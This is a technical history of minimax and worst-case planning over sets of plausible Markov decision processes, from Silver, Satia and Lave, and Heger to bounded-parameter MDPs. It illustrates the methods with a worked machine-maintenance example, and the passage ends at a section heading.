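# Minimax planning over a set of plausible Markov decision processes, from Satia and Lave (1973) and Heger (1994) to 2026

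## Markov decision processes, uncertain models and three criteria of choice

Minimax planning over a set of Markov decision processes is a method for choosing actions when a planner knows the probabilities of their consequences only roughly. The planner lists the models that the evidence leaves plausible, evaluates each course of action under the model least favourable to it, and chooses the course with the best result. The method belongs to operations research and to reinforcement learning, the part of machine learning in which a program improves its decisions through trial and error. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, traces the underlying model to planning problems of the late 1940s and 1950s, such as inventory management. Satia and Lave introduced planning for the worst plausible model in 1973, and Heger proposed a stricter criterion, which guards against the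 worst possible outcome, in 1994.

### The model and its solution

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model of repeated choice. It consists of a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a reward for each step and a transition model, which gives the probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$ of moving to state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier history. In the simple case used here, the reward $r(s,a)$ also depends only on the state and action.

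A policy, written $\pi$, is a rule for choosing actions. In general it may use the whole history, and it may toss a coin between actions. A stationary policy depends only on the current state, which makes it easier to store and deploy. The planner wants a high return, meaning the sum of all rewards after discounting: a reward that arrives $t$ steps from now counts $\gamma^t$ times its face value, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number below 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a payment of 10 three steps ahead counts as 7.29. One can also read $1-\gamma$ as the chance, at each step, that the whole process stops and pays nothing more. The value function of a policy gives its expected return from each starting state:

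$$v^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}^{\pi,P}\big[\, r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots \;\big|\; \text{start in } s \,\big],$$

where $r_0$, $r_1$, $r_2$ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and the superscripts name the policy and the transition model that produce them.

Trying every policy is hopeless. With two actions in each of 100 states there are $2^{100}$ stationary policies, about $10^{30}$, even without coin-tossing. The way round this is the Bellman equation, which ties the best achievable value of a state to the values of the states that may follow it:

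$$v(s) = \max_{a}\left\{ r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s') \right\}.$$

The best value of a state is thus the best action's immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the next state. Grand-Clément proves that the equation has exactly one solution, and that a stationary policy which takes a maximising action in every state is optimal from every starting state. A planner who knows the transition model therefore gains nothing by remembering past states and actions or by choosing actions at random.

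Value iteration solves the equation by starting from any guess at $v$ and repeatedly putting the current guess into the right-hand side to get the next one. If a guess is off by at most $d$ in every state, the next one is off by at most $\gamma d$, because the update averages the errors and then discounts them. After $t$ rounds, the error is at most $\gamma^t$ times the initial error. With $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions, each round takes on the order of $|S|^2|A|$ arithmetic operations.

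Policy iteration starts with a stationary policy and computes its value function exactly by solving a system of linear equations, one per state. It then switches in every state to the action that looks best given those values. It repeats both steps until the policy stops changing, at which point the policy is optimal.

Some terms from complexity theory help in comparing such methods. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than a polynomial in the length of the input, counted in digits. It is strongly polynomial if its number of arithmetic operations grows no faster than a polynomial in the count of input numbers, however many digits each number has. The usual bound on the rounds of value iteration contains the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$, so adding a single digit to the input by changing $\gamma$ from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the bound at least ten times larger. A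 problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. Nobody has found such an algorithm, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, a survey with the same main title as Grand-Clément's notes, point out that one can write an MDP with a known transition model as a linear programme and solve it in polynomial time.

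### A machine that may break

In a small example, a machine is either working or broken, and $\gamma = 0.9$. While the machine works, its operator has two actions. "Run" gives a reward of 10 and breaks the machine with probability $q$. "Maintain" gives a reward of 5 and never breaks it. When the machine is broken, the operator has no choice of action. The reward is −20, the cost of a repair, and the machine works again at the next step.

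Suppose the operator always runs the machine. Write $v_W$ for the value of the working state and $v_B$ for that of the broken one. Then

$$v_B = -20 + 0.9\,v_W, \qquad v_W = 10 + 0.9\left[(1-q)\,v_W + q\,v_B\right].$$

Substituting the expression for $v_B$ gives $v_W = 10 - 18q + (0.9 - 0.09q)\,v_W$, and hence

$$v_W = \frac{10 - 18q}{0.1 + 0.09q}.$$

For $q$ = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 this comes to 75.2, 54.2 and 36.2. Always maintaining gives a reward of 5 at every step, so its value is $5/(1-0.9) = 50$ for any $q$. The two policies have equal value at $q = 2/9$, or about 0.222, and running is better only when $q$ is smaller.

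Policy iteration and value iteration both reach this result. With $q = 0.2$, suppose policy iteration starts from "always maintain", which has a value of 50 in the working state and 25 in the broken one. Running once and maintaining ever after would be worth $10 + 0.9(0.8 \times 50 + 0.2 \times 25) = 50.5$, which is more than 50, so the policy switches to running. The new values are 54.2 and 28.8. A single step of maintenance would now yield only 53.8, so the algorithm stops. Value iteration takes longer. If it starts from zero, its successive values for the working state are 10, 14, 18.1 and 21.7. In the second round maintenance has the higher value (14 against 13.6), because the calculation already includes the loss from a breakdown but not most of the later income. Sixty rounds are enough to guarantee an error below 0.1.

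### Chance and ignorance

So far we have assumed that the operator knows $q$. In practice $q$ is an estimate from maintenance records, so the operator faces two kinds of uncertainty, which Rigter (2023), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, calls aleatoric and epistemic. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance and remains even when the model is known, while epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing the model.

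The machine example has both kinds of uncertainty. Even if the operator is sure that $q = 0.2$, breakdowns are random, so the discounted return under constant running has a standard deviation of about 19.5 around its mean of 54.2. If the operator knows only that $q$ lies between 0.1 and 0.3, the mean is also uncertain and could be anywhere from 36.2 to 75.2.

*Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a survey of methods that represent beliefs about the model as probabilities, describes how to measure chance and ignorance separately. If one executes a policy several times in a single MDP, the spread of the returns reflects chance. If one instead draws many MDPs from one's beliefs, executes the same policy several times in each, and averages the returns within each MDP, the spread of these averages reflects ignorance. The survey calls these internal and parametric uncertainty, respectively;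 other authors use different terms for the same division.

More data reduces the operator's uncertainty about $q$, but not the randomness of individual breakdowns. Twenty breakdowns in 100 runs give an estimate of 0.2 for $q$, with a standard error of 0.04. A band of two standard errors either way runs from 0.12 to 0.28, which includes the break-even point of 0.222. With 2,000 breakdowns in 10,000 runs, the band narrows to between 0.192 and 0.208, entirely below the break-even point, so the operator can be fairly confident that running is the better policy.

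The nominal model $\hat P$ is the planner's single best estimate of the transition model, and the uncertainty set $\mathcal{P}$ contains every transition model the planner considers plausible. Grand-Clément gives a simple way to build this set, which is to include every model whose probabilities all lie within some distance $\epsilon$ of the observed frequencies, with a smaller $\epsilon$ where there are many observations. If the machine's nominal $q$ is 0.2 and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the set contains every $q$ from 0.1 to 0.3.

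### Three criteria

The most common criterion takes the nominal model at face value and maximises the expected return:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}^{\pi,\hat P}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t\right],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call it risk-neutral, since only the mean of the return counts and its spread does not. An operator with a nominal $q$ of 0.2 compares 54.2 with 50 and runs the machine. If $q$ is really 0.3, this choice gives up 13.8 in expected return.

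The worst-model criterion also maximises an expected return, but under the least favourable model in the uncertainty set:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}}\ \mathbb{E}^{\pi,P}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t\right].$$

An MDP with an uncertainty set, solved in this way, is called a robust MDP. Researchers often picture it as a game in which the planner first commits to a policy and an imagined opponent, nature, then picks the model in which that policy does worst. If the operator runs the machine, nature sets $q$ to 0.3 and the value is 36.2. Maintaining the machine gives a value of 50 whichever model nature picks, so the operator maintains it.

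This criterion protects against uncertainty about the model but not against chance. As Rigter observes, it still averages over outcomes within each model, so it suits a policy that will be executed many times, because good and bad luck then cancel. If the operator owns 100 such machines, all with the same $q$ and breaking down independently, the standard deviation of the average return at $q = 0.2$ falls from 19.5 for one machine to about 2. But an error in the estimate of $q$ affects every machine in the same way, so adding machines does not average it out.

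Heger's worst-outcome criterion dispenses with averages altogether:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\omega \in \Omega_{\pi}}\ \sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t(\omega).$$

Here $\Omega_\pi$ is the set of all sequences of states and actions that can occur under the policy $\pi$, and $r_t(\omega)$ is the reward at step $t$ of the sequence $\omega$. (García and Fernández put an expectation sign in front of the sum, but the machine's rewards are fixed, so each sequence has only one return.) Probabilities matter in this formula only in determining which sequences can occur. If the operator always runs the machine, the worst sequence is one in which it breaks every time. Each cycle of a run and a repair then earns $10 - 0.9 \times 20 = -8$, so the return is negative, while maintenance is certain to bring 50. An operator who follows Heger therefore maintains the machine at $q = 0.3$ and would do the same at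 $q = 0.001$.

With the wide uncertainty set, worst-model and worst-outcome planning both choose maintenance, but with more data their choices differ. After the 10,000 runs described above, the worst plausible $q$ is 0.208. At that value running is worth 52.7, so the worst-model planner goes back to running. The worst-outcome planner still chooses maintenance, because no number of records can show that a breakdown is impossible. If the true model were known exactly, the uncertainty set would contain only that model, and the worst-model criterion would reduce to maximising expected return, while the worst-outcome criterion would remain as cautious as before.

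### The word "risk-sensitive"

A planner can depart from expected return under the nominal model because outcomes vary or because the model may be wrong. The literature does not always distinguish these two reasons, partly because authors have used "risk-sensitive" for both. Osogami (2012), in *Robustness and risk-sensitivity in Markov decision processes*, calls a problem robust when the parameters are uncertain and risk-sensitive when they are known. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* nearly reverses this, since the work it surveys as risk-sensitive deals mainly with risk from unknown parameters. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), "risk-sensitive" covers algorithms that assume the worst about the environment's randomness, which would include Heger's. *State-Augmentation Transformations for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2018) treats robust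 MDPs as one of two sides of risk, the "external" one.

García and Fernández have the most careful scheme of these. They divide worst-case criteria by the source of the uncertainty, which is chance in Heger's criterion and ignorance of the true model in robust MDPs. They reserve "risk-sensitive" for objectives with an adjustable parameter that sets how much weight risk receives. But they use "risk" for both kinds of uncertainty, and a reader who sees only "worst case" cannot tell whether an author means the minimum over chance outcomes or over plausible models.

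The confusion affects the argument as well as the labels. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) notes that optimal policies are quite sensitive to errors in the parameters of an MDP, then offers worst-case control in Heger's sense as an example of a remedy. For the machine, that remedy works against a wrong estimate of $q$ only because it ignores the size of $q$. It fails if the estimated model wrongly gives a breakdown probability of zero, because a planner who applies the worst-outcome criterion to that model will run the machine. An uncertainty set that admits small positive values of $q$ would at least include the possibility of a breakdown.

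Satia and Lave's method and Heger's rule both count as risk-sensitive planning for the worst case when the term is used broadly, but they solve different problems and need different information. A planner using Satia and Lave's method has to specify which probabilities are plausible, while one using Heger's rule has to specify only which events are possible.

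## Planning for the worst plausible transition probabilities, 1963–2000

The earliest work on uncertain transition probabilities averaged over the plausible models instead of guarding against the worst one. Silver (1963), in *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities or Rewards*, objected that practically every application of Markov processes treated the probabilities and rewards as exactly known. He wrote the report at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology under Ronald Howard, whose 1960 book had set out policy iteration. In Silver's Bayesian approach, the analyst expresses prior knowledge as probabilities over the unknown quantities and revises them as observations come in.

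### Averaging over the plausible models

In Silver's simpler scheme, the analyst has a list of complete transition matrices, one of which governs the process, and gives each a probability. After observing some transitions, the analyst applies Bayes' rule, multiplying the probability of each matrix by the likelihood of those transitions under it and then rescaling the results to sum to 1. Suppose the operator of the machine considers $q = 0.1$ and $q = 0.3$ equally likely. A breakdown on the first run raises the probability of 0.3 from 0.5 to 0.75, while ten runs without a breakdown would instead lower it to about 0.07.

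Silver's running example has two mice that look alike but behave differently. An observer watches one of them move between two cages and has to say which mouse it is. Saying "mouse 2" when it is mouse 1 incurs a loss of 16, and the opposite mistake incurs a loss of 5. The observer can also watch another move before deciding, but this adds to the loss. With one observation left and the mouse in cage 1, the observer minimizes expected loss by saying "mouse 2" if the probability that it is mouse 1 is below 0.194, saying "mouse 1" if that probability is above 0.407, and watching another move if it is between the two.

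Silver found these thresholds by dynamic programming, working backwards from the last decision and keeping track of both the cage and the current probability. The number of candidate matrices limits what one can compute, because each extra mouse adds another continuous variable, while an extra cage adds only one more possible position.

His other scheme puts a distribution directly on the unknown probabilities. For a state with $k$ possible successors, whose probabilities are $x_1, \dots, x_k$, Silver used what he called the multidimensional Beta distribution, now better known as the Dirichlet distribution:

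$$f(x_1,\dots,x_k) \;\propto\; x_1^{m_1-1}\,x_2^{m_2-1}\cdots x_k^{m_k-1}.$$

The mean of $x_j$ is $m_j$ divided by the sum of all the $m$'s. If the process then moves $f_j$ times to successor $j$, the new parameter is $m_j + f_j$. An operator who starts with parameters 2 for a breakdown and 8 for no breakdown has a mean of 0.2 for $q$ and a standard deviation of 0.12. After 20 breakdowns in 100 runs, the parameters are 22 and 88. The mean is still 0.2, but the standard deviation has fallen to 0.04.

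This distribution is convenient but not very flexible. Once the means are set, its $k$ parameters leave only one number to control all the variances. Silver looked for a family that would let the analyst set each variance separately, but did not find one. He also assumed that the probabilities in different rows of the matrix are independent.

Neither scheme solved an MDP with unknown probabilities. Silver's decision makers choose whether to use a process, or say which matrix governs it, but they do not keep choosing actions while they learn. He called policy iteration with an uncertain matrix "quite formidable". He also noticed that one can treat the unknown matrix as chosen by an opponent, or nature, who may not change it afterwards. But he did not expect game theory to be useful for Markov problems soon, although Shapley had analysed the control of Markov chains as a game in 1953 (van Hee,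 1978).

In 1961 Richard Bellman had pointed out that the full Bayesian problem becomes an ordinary one if the state is enlarged to include the planner's current beliefs. In the machine example, the new state records whether the machine works, how many runs have ended in a breakdown and how many have not. The planner's beliefs determine the transition probabilities between these states, so the ordinary Bellman equation applies.

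The enlarged problem is hard to solve because, as van Hee notes, it has essentially infinitely many states even when the original has finitely many. Value iteration still works, since the first $n$ rounds involve only the finitely many paths of length $n$, but their number grows quickly. With two states and two actions there are $4^{10}$ paths of ten steps, about a million, and with four states and two actions there are $8^{10}$, about a billion. Many of these paths produce the same counts and hence the same beliefs, which reduces the computation, but not enough. According to van Hee, even the examples with two states and two actions in Martin's *Bayesian decision problems and Markov chains* (1967) took a great deal of computing time.

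Osgood, in a report for the University of California at Los Angeles, also applied Bayesian decision theory to Howard's problem when the transition probabilities are uncertain, treating the gain from each policy as a random variable.

### The max-min problem

Van Hee observed that a single strategy is best under every possible value of the unknown parameter only in trivial cases, so a planner who does not know the model needs a rule for combining results across models. Van Hee preferred Bayesian averaging to the worst-model criterion because averaging leads to an ordinary MDP and lets the planner express how much each model matters. Van Hee also warned that the worst-model criterion can have odd implications.

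In *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities*, Satia and Lave (1973) studied processes with finitely many states and discounted rewards. In the game-theoretic half of the paper, they posed a max-min problem, which applies the worst-model criterion, and a max-max problem, which assumes the most favourable model.

Let $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ be the set of plausible next-state distributions for state $s$ and action $a$. The Bellman equation for the max-min problem is

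$$v(s) = \max_{a}\left\{ r(s,a) + \gamma \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} p(s')\, v(s') \right\}.$$

The max-min Bellman equation differs from the ordinary one only in taking a minimum over the plausible transition distributions. For each state and action, one first solves an inner problem, finding the plausible distribution with the lowest expected future value, and then compares actions as usual. Replacing the minimum with a maximum gives the equation for the max-max problem.

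For the machine with $q$ anywhere between 0.1 and 0.3, the equation for the working state is

$$v_W = \max\left\{\, 10 + 0.9 \min_{0.1 \le q \le 0.3}\big[(1-q)\,v_W + q\,v_B\big],\;\; 5 + 0.9\,v_W \right\},$$

and $v_B = -20 + 0.9\,v_W$ as before. The inner problem is easy here. A working machine is worth more than a broken one, so nature picks the highest breakdown probability, 0.3.

The equation assumes that nature can solve each inner problem separately. This requires a rectangular uncertainty set, in which nature's choice for one state and action does not restrict its choice for any other. Silver's list of matrices generally lacks this property. Suppose one matrix combines rare breakdowns with unreliable repairs, and another combines frequent breakdowns with reliable repairs. Nature must choose one matrix or the other, but the equation would also allow frequent breakdowns with unreliable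 repairs. Iyengar (2002) proved in *Robust dynamic programming* that the equation is valid under the rectangularity condition, and noted that the earlier papers had not discussed this condition.

When the equation holds, the planner needs neither memory nor randomisation, just as with a known model. In *Efficient Solutions to Factored MDPs with Imprecise Transition Probabilities*, Delgado, Sanner and de Barros credit Satia and Lave with the result that the max-min problem always has an optimal policy that is stationary and deterministic. They also note that nature may pick a different distribution at each step, so the method covers probabilities that change over time, provided they stay inside the set. This differs from Silver's formulation, in which the opponent chooses only once.

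For a fixed stationary policy and discounted rewards over an infinite horizon, this difference does not matter, because nature gains nothing by switching. With other objectives, it can change the decision. Lecture slides from PRISM, a software project for checking probabilistic models, give an example in which the goal is to arrive after exactly two steps. One action arrives with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6 and otherwise leaves the system where it is. Trying it twice reaches the goal on time if the first try fails and the second succeeds. If nature must keep to one probability $p$, the worst chance is the minimum of $p(1-p)$, which is 0.24. If nature may change the probability between tries, the worst chance is $0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.16$. Another route reaches the goal on time with probability 0.2, so the planner should take it only if nature may change the probability between tries.

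### Policy iteration against nature

Satia and Lave solved the max-min problem with a variant of policy iteration. The natural variant keeps the ordinary algorithm's two steps, but it evaluates each policy under the least favourable plausible model and solves the inner minimization again when it compares actions.

The evaluation step is itself an MDP, with nature as the decision maker. The planner's policy is fixed, and in each state nature chooses among the plausible transition distributions for the policy's action so as to minimise the policy's value. One can therefore run a second policy iteration inside the first.

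Suppose the machine example starts with the policy "always run" and nature's choice of $q = 0.1$. The working state is then worth 75.2 and the broken state 47.7. Because the broken state is worth less, more breakdowns lower the values, so nature raises $q$ to its upper limit of 0.3. The values fall to 36.2 and 12.6. The broken state is still worth less, so nature keeps $q$ at 0.3, and the worst-case value of always running is 36.2 from the working state.

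Now the planner compares actions. A single step of maintenance, followed by the old policy, is worth $5 + 0.9 \times 36.2 = 37.6$. This exceeds 36.2, so the policy switches to "always maintain", whose values are 50 and 25 whatever nature does. In the next comparison, a single run under the worst plausible $q$ is worth

$$10 + 0.9\,(0.7 \times 50 + 0.3 \times 25) = 48.25,$$

which is less than 50. The policy survives the check and the algorithm stops.

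If the evaluation step is exact, no switch lowers the value of any state. The procedure must then end, because there are finitely many deterministic stationary policies, though later researchers doubted whether the early published algorithms always converge. Each evaluation can take a lot of computation when many states have large sets of plausible distributions, because it has to find the worst distribution for every state, perhaps several times.

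For the max-max problem, the same procedure uses the most favourable distribution. It starts from "always maintain". Running for one step at $q = 0.1$ is worth 52.75, so the policy switches to running, which is then worth 75.2. Maintaining for one step would now yield only 72.7, so the algorithm stops.

The cautious policy, maintaining, is worth 13.8 more than running if $q = 0.3$, but 4.2 less if $q = 0.2$ and 25.2 less if $q = 0.1$. The loss at the low end of the interval is therefore larger than the gain at the high end. The max-min criterion does not account for this asymmetry, and maintaining would still be the max-min choice if running were worth 1,000 at $q = 0.1$.

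### Bounds for the Bayesian problem

The max-min and max-max values also bound the best return a Bayesian planner can get by averaging over the models in the uncertainty set, whatever weights the planner gives them. The max-min policy earns at least the max-min value under every plausible model, so its average return is at least that high, and the best Bayesian policy does at least as well. No policy earns more than the max-max value under any plausible model, so no policy can average more than that.

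Satia and Lave used these bounds to build an implicit enumeration algorithm, a search that rules out groups of candidates without examining each one. One can picture the search as a tree whose branches are the planner's actions and the observed next states. At the tips, where the calculation stops, the value of the remaining future lies between the max-min and max-max values. Working back from the tips gives a lower and an upper bound for each action at the root. The search can drop any action whose upper bound is below another action's lower bound.

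Suppose the operator's beliefs about $q$ lie between 0.1 and 0.3, with a mean of 0.2. Searching one step ahead puts the value of running between 50.5 and 72.8 and that of maintenance between 50 and 72.7, so the search cannot yet drop either. Searching further ahead helps because discounting shrinks the gap at the tips of the search tree. The gap between the two values in the working state is 25.2 at the start, but it contributes at most 8.8 ten steps ahead and at most 0.13 fifty steps ahead. However, the number of branches grows with every step, so good bounds are very important in this kind of search.

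These particular bounds are loose. If $q$ is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.3, running the machine forever has an average value of 55.7. An operator who learned the true $q$ at the start could run the machine if $q$ were 0.1 and maintain it if $q$ were 0.3, for an average of 62.6. The Bayesian value must lie between 55.7 and 62.6, a much narrower range than 50 to 75.2.

A Bayesian operator with these beliefs starts by running the machine and learns from the results. If breakdowns are frequent, the operator eventually switches to maintenance and stays with it, since maintenance reveals nothing new about $q$. The max-min operator maintains the machine from the first day and so never gathers the records that might show $q$ to be 0.1. The max-min equation has no term for the value of information, because the uncertainty set stays the same however long the process runs.

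Van Hee credits only Satia and Lave, among several authors, with trying to exploit the special structure of the enlarged Bayesian problem. Still, their largest examples had only four states and two actions, which they considered "moderate-size".

Satia and Lave also discussed asymptotically Bayes-optimal policies, which generally means policies that may fall short of the Bayesian optimum early on but approach it as observations accumulate. Such policies can be much easier to compute. For example, a planner might score each action under every plausible model, average the scores using current beliefs, and choose the action with the highest average. Van Hee later studied rules of this type and proved that they maximise the long-run average return under conditions that guarantee enough information about every unknown distribution. Some such condition is necessary because, in the machine example,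 an operator who settles on maintenance too early collects no more evidence. For discounted returns, van Hee knew of no such rule that is optimal in general, though some special models, including a simple inventory problem, have one.

Branch and bound is still used for planning with several models. In *Decomposition methods for solving Markov decision processes with multiple models*, Steimle (2021) considers a finite list of models, similar to Silver's, and seeks a policy with the best average or the best worst-case performance over the list. Earlier exact methods relied on mixed-integer programming (optimisation in which some variables must be whole numbers) and could solve only small instances. A branch-and-bound search over policies was significantly faster in numerical experiments.

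Ahluwalia, Steimle and Denton (2021), in *Policy Based Branch and Bound*, applied the approach to problems without a final step. Their search still enumerates policies and uses bounds to eliminate them, as in 1973. At each node of the search tree, they solve an easier, relaxed version of the problem by value iteration or policy iteration, which gives an upper bound. They measured the trade-off between solving this version more precisely, which gives a tighter bound and so may eliminate more policies, and the extra computing time this takes.

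### Probabilities bounded by linear inequalities

A planner can easily specify an interval for a single breakdown probability, but with more than two successor states, the planner may also know something about how their probabilities relate to one another. In *Markov Decision Processes with Imprecise Transition Probabilities*, White and Eldeib (1994) let the planner describe the distribution for each state and action with any finite number of linear inequalities. They thought this form well suited to statistical confidence limits and to verbal statements of likelihood, such as an expert saying that one outcome is at most twice as likely as another.

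Delgado and colleagues give an example with three outcomes:

$$p_1 \le \tfrac23, \qquad p_3 \le \tfrac23, \qquad p_2 \le 2p_1, \qquad p_1+p_2+p_3 = 1.$$

Together with the requirement that no probability be negative, these conditions enclose a five-sided region. Expected value is linear in the probabilities, so its minimum lies at a corner of the region, and the inner problem is a linear programme. If the three outcomes have values 10, 0 and 5, the worst-case distribution is $(\tfrac13, \tfrac23, 0)$, which puts as much weight as possible on the second outcome and gives an expected value of 3.33.

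A planner who knew only the range of each probability would have to be more pessimistic. In the same region, $p_1$ ranges from 1/9 to 2/3, and the other two range from 0 to 2/3. Those ranges alone would permit $(\tfrac19, \tfrac23, \tfrac29)$, with an expected value of 2.22. The expert's remark rules this distribution out because it makes the second outcome six times as likely as the first. The extra inequality therefore raises the worst case by half but makes the inner problem harder.

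White and Eldeib computed max-min policies with three methods. The simplest is successive approximation, another name for value iteration, which solves the inner problem for every state and action in each round. For the machine, starting from zero, the value of the working state after each of the first four rounds is 10, 14, 17.6 and 20.8. The best action is "maintain" by the second round, but the value approaches 50 slowly, and the error is still above 0.1 after 57 rounds.

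Modified policy iteration chooses a policy, then runs several value updates for that policy alone before comparing actions again. This reduces the work per round by avoiding both the exact evaluation in policy iteration and the comparison of every action in every round of value iteration. In the machine example, the algorithm could choose "maintain" after the first round. Ten further updates of that policy would bring the working state's value to 36.1 without comparing "maintain" with "run" again.

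Reward revision replaces the transition model with a simpler one and corrects the rewards for the difference. In the machine example, the simpler model could be one in which running never breaks the machine. With state values of 50 and 25, the true worst-case expectation after a run is 42.5, whereas the simple model gives 50. The reward for running therefore falls from 10 to $10 - 0.9 \times 7.5 = 3.25$. Running in the simple model is then worth $3.25 + 45 = 48.25$, the same as in the real problem. An algorithm can do several updates that take little compute with the simple model before it recalculates the correction.

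With bounds on the error, the planner can tell when to stop and avoid unnecessary rounds. Suppose every state's value rises by at least $c$ in one round. Every value must then rise by at least $\gamma c$ in the next round, $\gamma^2 c$ in the one after, and so on, for a further total of at least $\gamma c/(1-\gamma)$. The same argument with the largest rise gives an upper bound.

In the third round of the machine example, the working state rises from 14 to 17.6 and the broken state from −11 to −7.4. Both rise by 3.6, so each has exactly $9 \times 3.6 = 32.4$ still to gain. This gives the final values, 50 and 25, after three rounds instead of dozens. Few problems have equal rises in every state, but White and Eldeib derived bounds for the imprecise case that were at least as tight as those then available for known probabilities.

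Iyengar objected that none of the papers in this line of work, from Satia and Lave to White and Eldeib, explained how to construct the set of plausible probabilities, and that solving the resulting problem took at least an order of magnitude more effort than solving an ordinary MDP.

### Intervals and sorting

Restricting the inequalities to separate intervals largely addresses the complaint about the amount of computation. *Bounded Parameter Markov Decision Processes* (Givan, Leach and Dean, 1997), a Brown University technical report, defined a bounded-parameter MDP as the set of all ordinary MDPs whose transition probabilities and rewards lie between given lower and upper bounds. The journal version, *Bounded-parameter Markov decision processes*, appeared in 2000.

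Their other motive, besides uncertainty about the model, was aggregation, in which a planner merges similar states to make a large problem manageable. The states in a merged group usually have slightly different transition probabilities, and an interval can cover them all. The intervals then represent the detail lost in merging, even if the planner knows the original model exactly.

The inner problem for intervals is still a linear programme, but sorting the successors by value solves it without a general optimisation routine. Each successor first receives the lower bound on its probability. The worst case then gives the remaining probability to the successor with the lowest value until it reaches its upper bound, then to the next lowest, and so on until the probabilities sum to 1.

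Take three successors with values 10, 5 and 0 and intervals [0.2, 0.6], [0.1, 0.5] and [0.2, 0.5]. The lower limits add up to 0.5, which leaves 0.5 to distribute. The successor worth 0 can take 0.3 more before it reaches 0.5. The remaining 0.2 goes to the successor worth 5, which ends at 0.3, and the one worth 10 stays at 0.2:

$$0.2 \times 10 + 0.3 \times 5 + 0.5 \times 0 = 3.5.$$

To find the best case, one assigns the spare probability to the highest-valued successors first. The successor worth 10 rises to 0.6, the remaining 0.1 raises the one worth 5 to 0.2, and the one worth 0 stays at 0.2. The expected value is 7.

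No other allocation gives an expected value below 3.5. If one successor's probability is below its upper limit while a higher-valued successor's probability is above its lower limit, moving a little probability from the higher-valued successor to the lower-valued one reduces the expected value. A minimizing distribution therefore allows no such move, and the filling procedure produces a distribution of this kind.

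The order of the successor states depends only on their current values, so one sort per round of value iteration is enough for all states and actions. Each inner problem then takes a single pass through the sorted list. The total work per round grows in the same way as for an ordinary MDP.

Some stated limits may be unattainable because the probabilities must add up to 1. PRISM's slides give an example with two successors whose intervals are [0.1, 0.4] and [0.5, 0.8]. A probability of 0.1 for the first would require 0.9 for the second, which is above its limit of 0.8. The attainable intervals are therefore [0.2, 0.4] and [0.6, 0.8]. The filling procedure handles this automatically because it always ends with a proper distribution.

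Givan and colleagues attached an interval to the value of each state as well. For a given policy, their interval policy evaluation computes the narrowest range that contains the policy's value in every MDP of the set. For the working machine, the range is 36.2 to 75.2 under "always run" and exactly 50 under "always maintain". Neither range lies wholly above the other, so the planner has to decide how to rank them. Ranking by the lower ends gives the max-min choice, and ranking by the upper ends gives the max-max choice. Their interval value iteration, a variant of ordinary value iteration, computes an optimal policy under either ranking.

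As for where the intervals come from, one answer in PRISM's slides is to count transitions and apply Hoeffding's inequality, a guarantee that holds whatever the true probability is. After $N$ observations, the estimate is within

$$\delta = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\eta)}{2N}}$$

of the truth with probability at least $1-\eta$. With 20 breakdowns in 100 runs and $\eta = 0.05$, the margin is 0.136, so the interval for $q$ runs from 0.064 to 0.336 and the max-min operator maintains. With 2,000 breakdowns in 10,000 runs, the margin shrinks to 0.014 and the upper limit to 0.214, low enough for the operator to run the machine. To guarantee all the intervals in a model at once, one divides $\eta$ among the uncertain transitions, which widens each interval somewhat.

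Wu and Koutsoukos (2008) extended bounded-parameter MDPs to reachability problems, in which the planner maximises the probability of ever reaching a goal, without discounting. The inner problem is the same. In a robot example from PRISM's slides, going south reaches the goal directly with a probability of at least 0.39 and has a small chance of reaching a second position, where the worst-case probability of success is 0.46. Going east reaches the second position with probability 0.6 and otherwise leaves the robot where it is. Value iteration gives 0.39 for the starting position in the first round and 0.436 in the second, with south as the better action. From the third round east is better, because the robot can keep trying until it moves, and the value climbs towards 0.46.

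Without discounting, however, the worst case depends heavily on whether an interval includes zero. Suppose that each attempt reaches the goal with a probability between $\epsilon$ and 0.1 and otherwise changes nothing. For any positive $\epsilon$, repeated attempts eventually succeed with probability 1, but if $\epsilon$ is zero, nature can make every attempt fail, and the worst-case probability drops to 0. PRISM's slides therefore include the assumption that every interval either has a positive lower limit or is exactly zero. Discounting removes the jump. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a payment of 1 on arrival, the worst-case value at $\epsilon = 0.001$ is about 0.009, close to the value of zero at $\epsilon = 0$.

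## Heger's worst-outcome criterion and Q̂-learning, 1994–2002

Heger (1994), in *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, objected that most research on reinforcement learning judged policies by their expected total discounted cost, although expected value can be misleading. Heger chose the minimax, or worst-outcome, criterion from the many existing alternatives in decision theory, and gave dynamic-programming algorithms and a learning algorithm for it.

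Law (2005), in *Risk-Directed Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, a master's thesis at McGill University, compares two actions that have the same mean reward, 100, but different risks. The first gives 300 with probability 0.2 and 50 otherwise. The second gives 210 or 190 with probability 0.2 each, and about 33 otherwise. The first has the better worst outcome, 50 against 33, but the second has the lower standard deviation, 82 against 100. Someone who stops using the mean therefore still has to decide which other feature of the outcomes matters.

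### A recursive equation for the worst return

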